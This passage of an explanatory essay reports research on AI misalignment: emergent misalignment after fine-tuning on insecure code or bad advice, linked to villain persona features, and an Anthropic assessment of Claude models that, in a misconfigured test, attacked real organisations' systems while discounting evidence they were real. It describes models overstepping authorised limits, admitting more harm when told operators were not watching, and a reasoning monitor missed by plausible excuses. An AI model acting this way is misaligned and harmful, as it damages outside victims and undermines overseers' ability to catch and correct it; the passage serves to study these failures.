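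Suppose developers trained one system only on fixed text and tests, and another among partners who adapted to it. If the first did just as well as the second with unfamiliar partners who kept changing their strategies, practice with adaptive partners would matter less than Trivedi and colleagues think. The evidence against their view would be stronger if systems trained like the first also got better at dealing with such partners as they became more capable.

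Existing experiments support both sides. None of the models in Huynh and colleagues' study consistently found the most profitable response, even to five partners that followed simple fixed rules. But some reasoning models attended closely to their partner's strategy, which suggests that some of this skill can come without special practice. Neither result settles the matter, because the models were probably trained on text about games like these, and repeated games with fixed partners are much simpler than a society.

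### Villains in the training data

The game experiments mostly show models helping too little or cooperating out of habit. Other research has produced models that sound malicious. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave a language model further training, called fine-tuning, on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), models with this problem may recommend self-harm or say that they want to take over the world.

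Fine-tuning on bad advice, like fine-tuning on bad code, can make a model misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which the small open model OLMo 3 7B was fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The experimenters asked it 44 questions and scored each answer from 0 to 9, counting anything below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned. Afterwards, more than 40% were misaligned. Questions about safety and harm produced the most misaligned answers, but questions about everyday relationships also produced some.

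Such high rates are not inevitable. *Activation Oracles* fine-tuned six models on narrow kinds of bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Only one became noticeably misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time.

A leading explanation is that the model has learned to imitate many characters from human writing, and that harmful training leads it to imitate a villain. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. They found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When they strengthened single features in models that had behaved well, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains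 and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying the relevant character inside a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Anthropic also found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the misalignment disappeared when the company first trained the models on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. This suggests the models had generalised from what cheating implies about a character, not just from the cheating itself.

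The evidence is still incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one model on six sets of harmful examples and found that the sets produced different kinds of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether such training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

The clearest sign of malice would be a model that gave something up to hurt people. A model gives up nothing by saying in a chat that it wants to rule the world, so such statements are weak evidence of malice. But a system that consistently played a villain while it controlled real machinery could do the same harm as one that was actually malicious. In Anthropic's experiments, standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it carried out tasks.

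These findings weaken the earlier argument that AI is more likely to become indifferent than malicious by accident, because indifference requires less of it. Human writing contains malicious characters as well as kind ones, and a small amount of bad training can make a model act like the malicious ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small amount of good training can reverse the effect. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would still resemble characters from human writing, especially if most of its training came from other sources.

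### Recklessness in real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models did harm outside a laboratory. The company had asked the models to break into imaginary computer systems as a test of their skills, and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the set-up gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

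When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then showed the same information, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. So the model could recognise the evidence but discounted it while pursuing its task.

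Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, when the signs that the target was real were made stronger, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the same route.

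The earlier formula helps to interpret this. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders are real, *H* the harm to them, *g* the gain from continuing and *w* the agent's weight on their welfare. The agent should continue only if

*g* > *q* × *w* × *H*

An agent with a positive *w* will stop if *q* or *H* is high enough. A completely indifferent agent would ignore *q*, unless real victims affected its goal in some other way. Mythos 5 barely responded to moderate evidence but did respond to certainty. This could mean that it gave outsiders a small weight, or that it was following a rule against attacking real targets and applied the rule only when it couldn't explain the evidence away.

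The other models' behaviour adds to this uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This shows some respect for permission, which is different from concern for the people affected. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but carried on in most replays.

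Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet. Like the AI that doesn't check whether anyone lives on a building site, it skipped an easy check, which is some evidence that it gave little weight to the people who might be there. The incidents don't suggest malice, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no sign that the models chose victims in order to hurt them.

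The models were also following instructions to break into a system, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. These findings come from Anthropic's investigation of its own products, though it has given the research organisation METR access to investigate independently.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more reckless. However, the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true in this test.

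A reminder to stay within the task's limits also had a short-lived effect. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. People could still intervene in these incidents, for instance by cutting off the model's access. They could not rely on doing that with an AI as powerful as the parking lot analogy assumes.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic told it that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. One of the company's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A model that reasons its way to the false conclusion that its victims aren't real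 can therefore mislead the people overseeing it without trying to deceive them.
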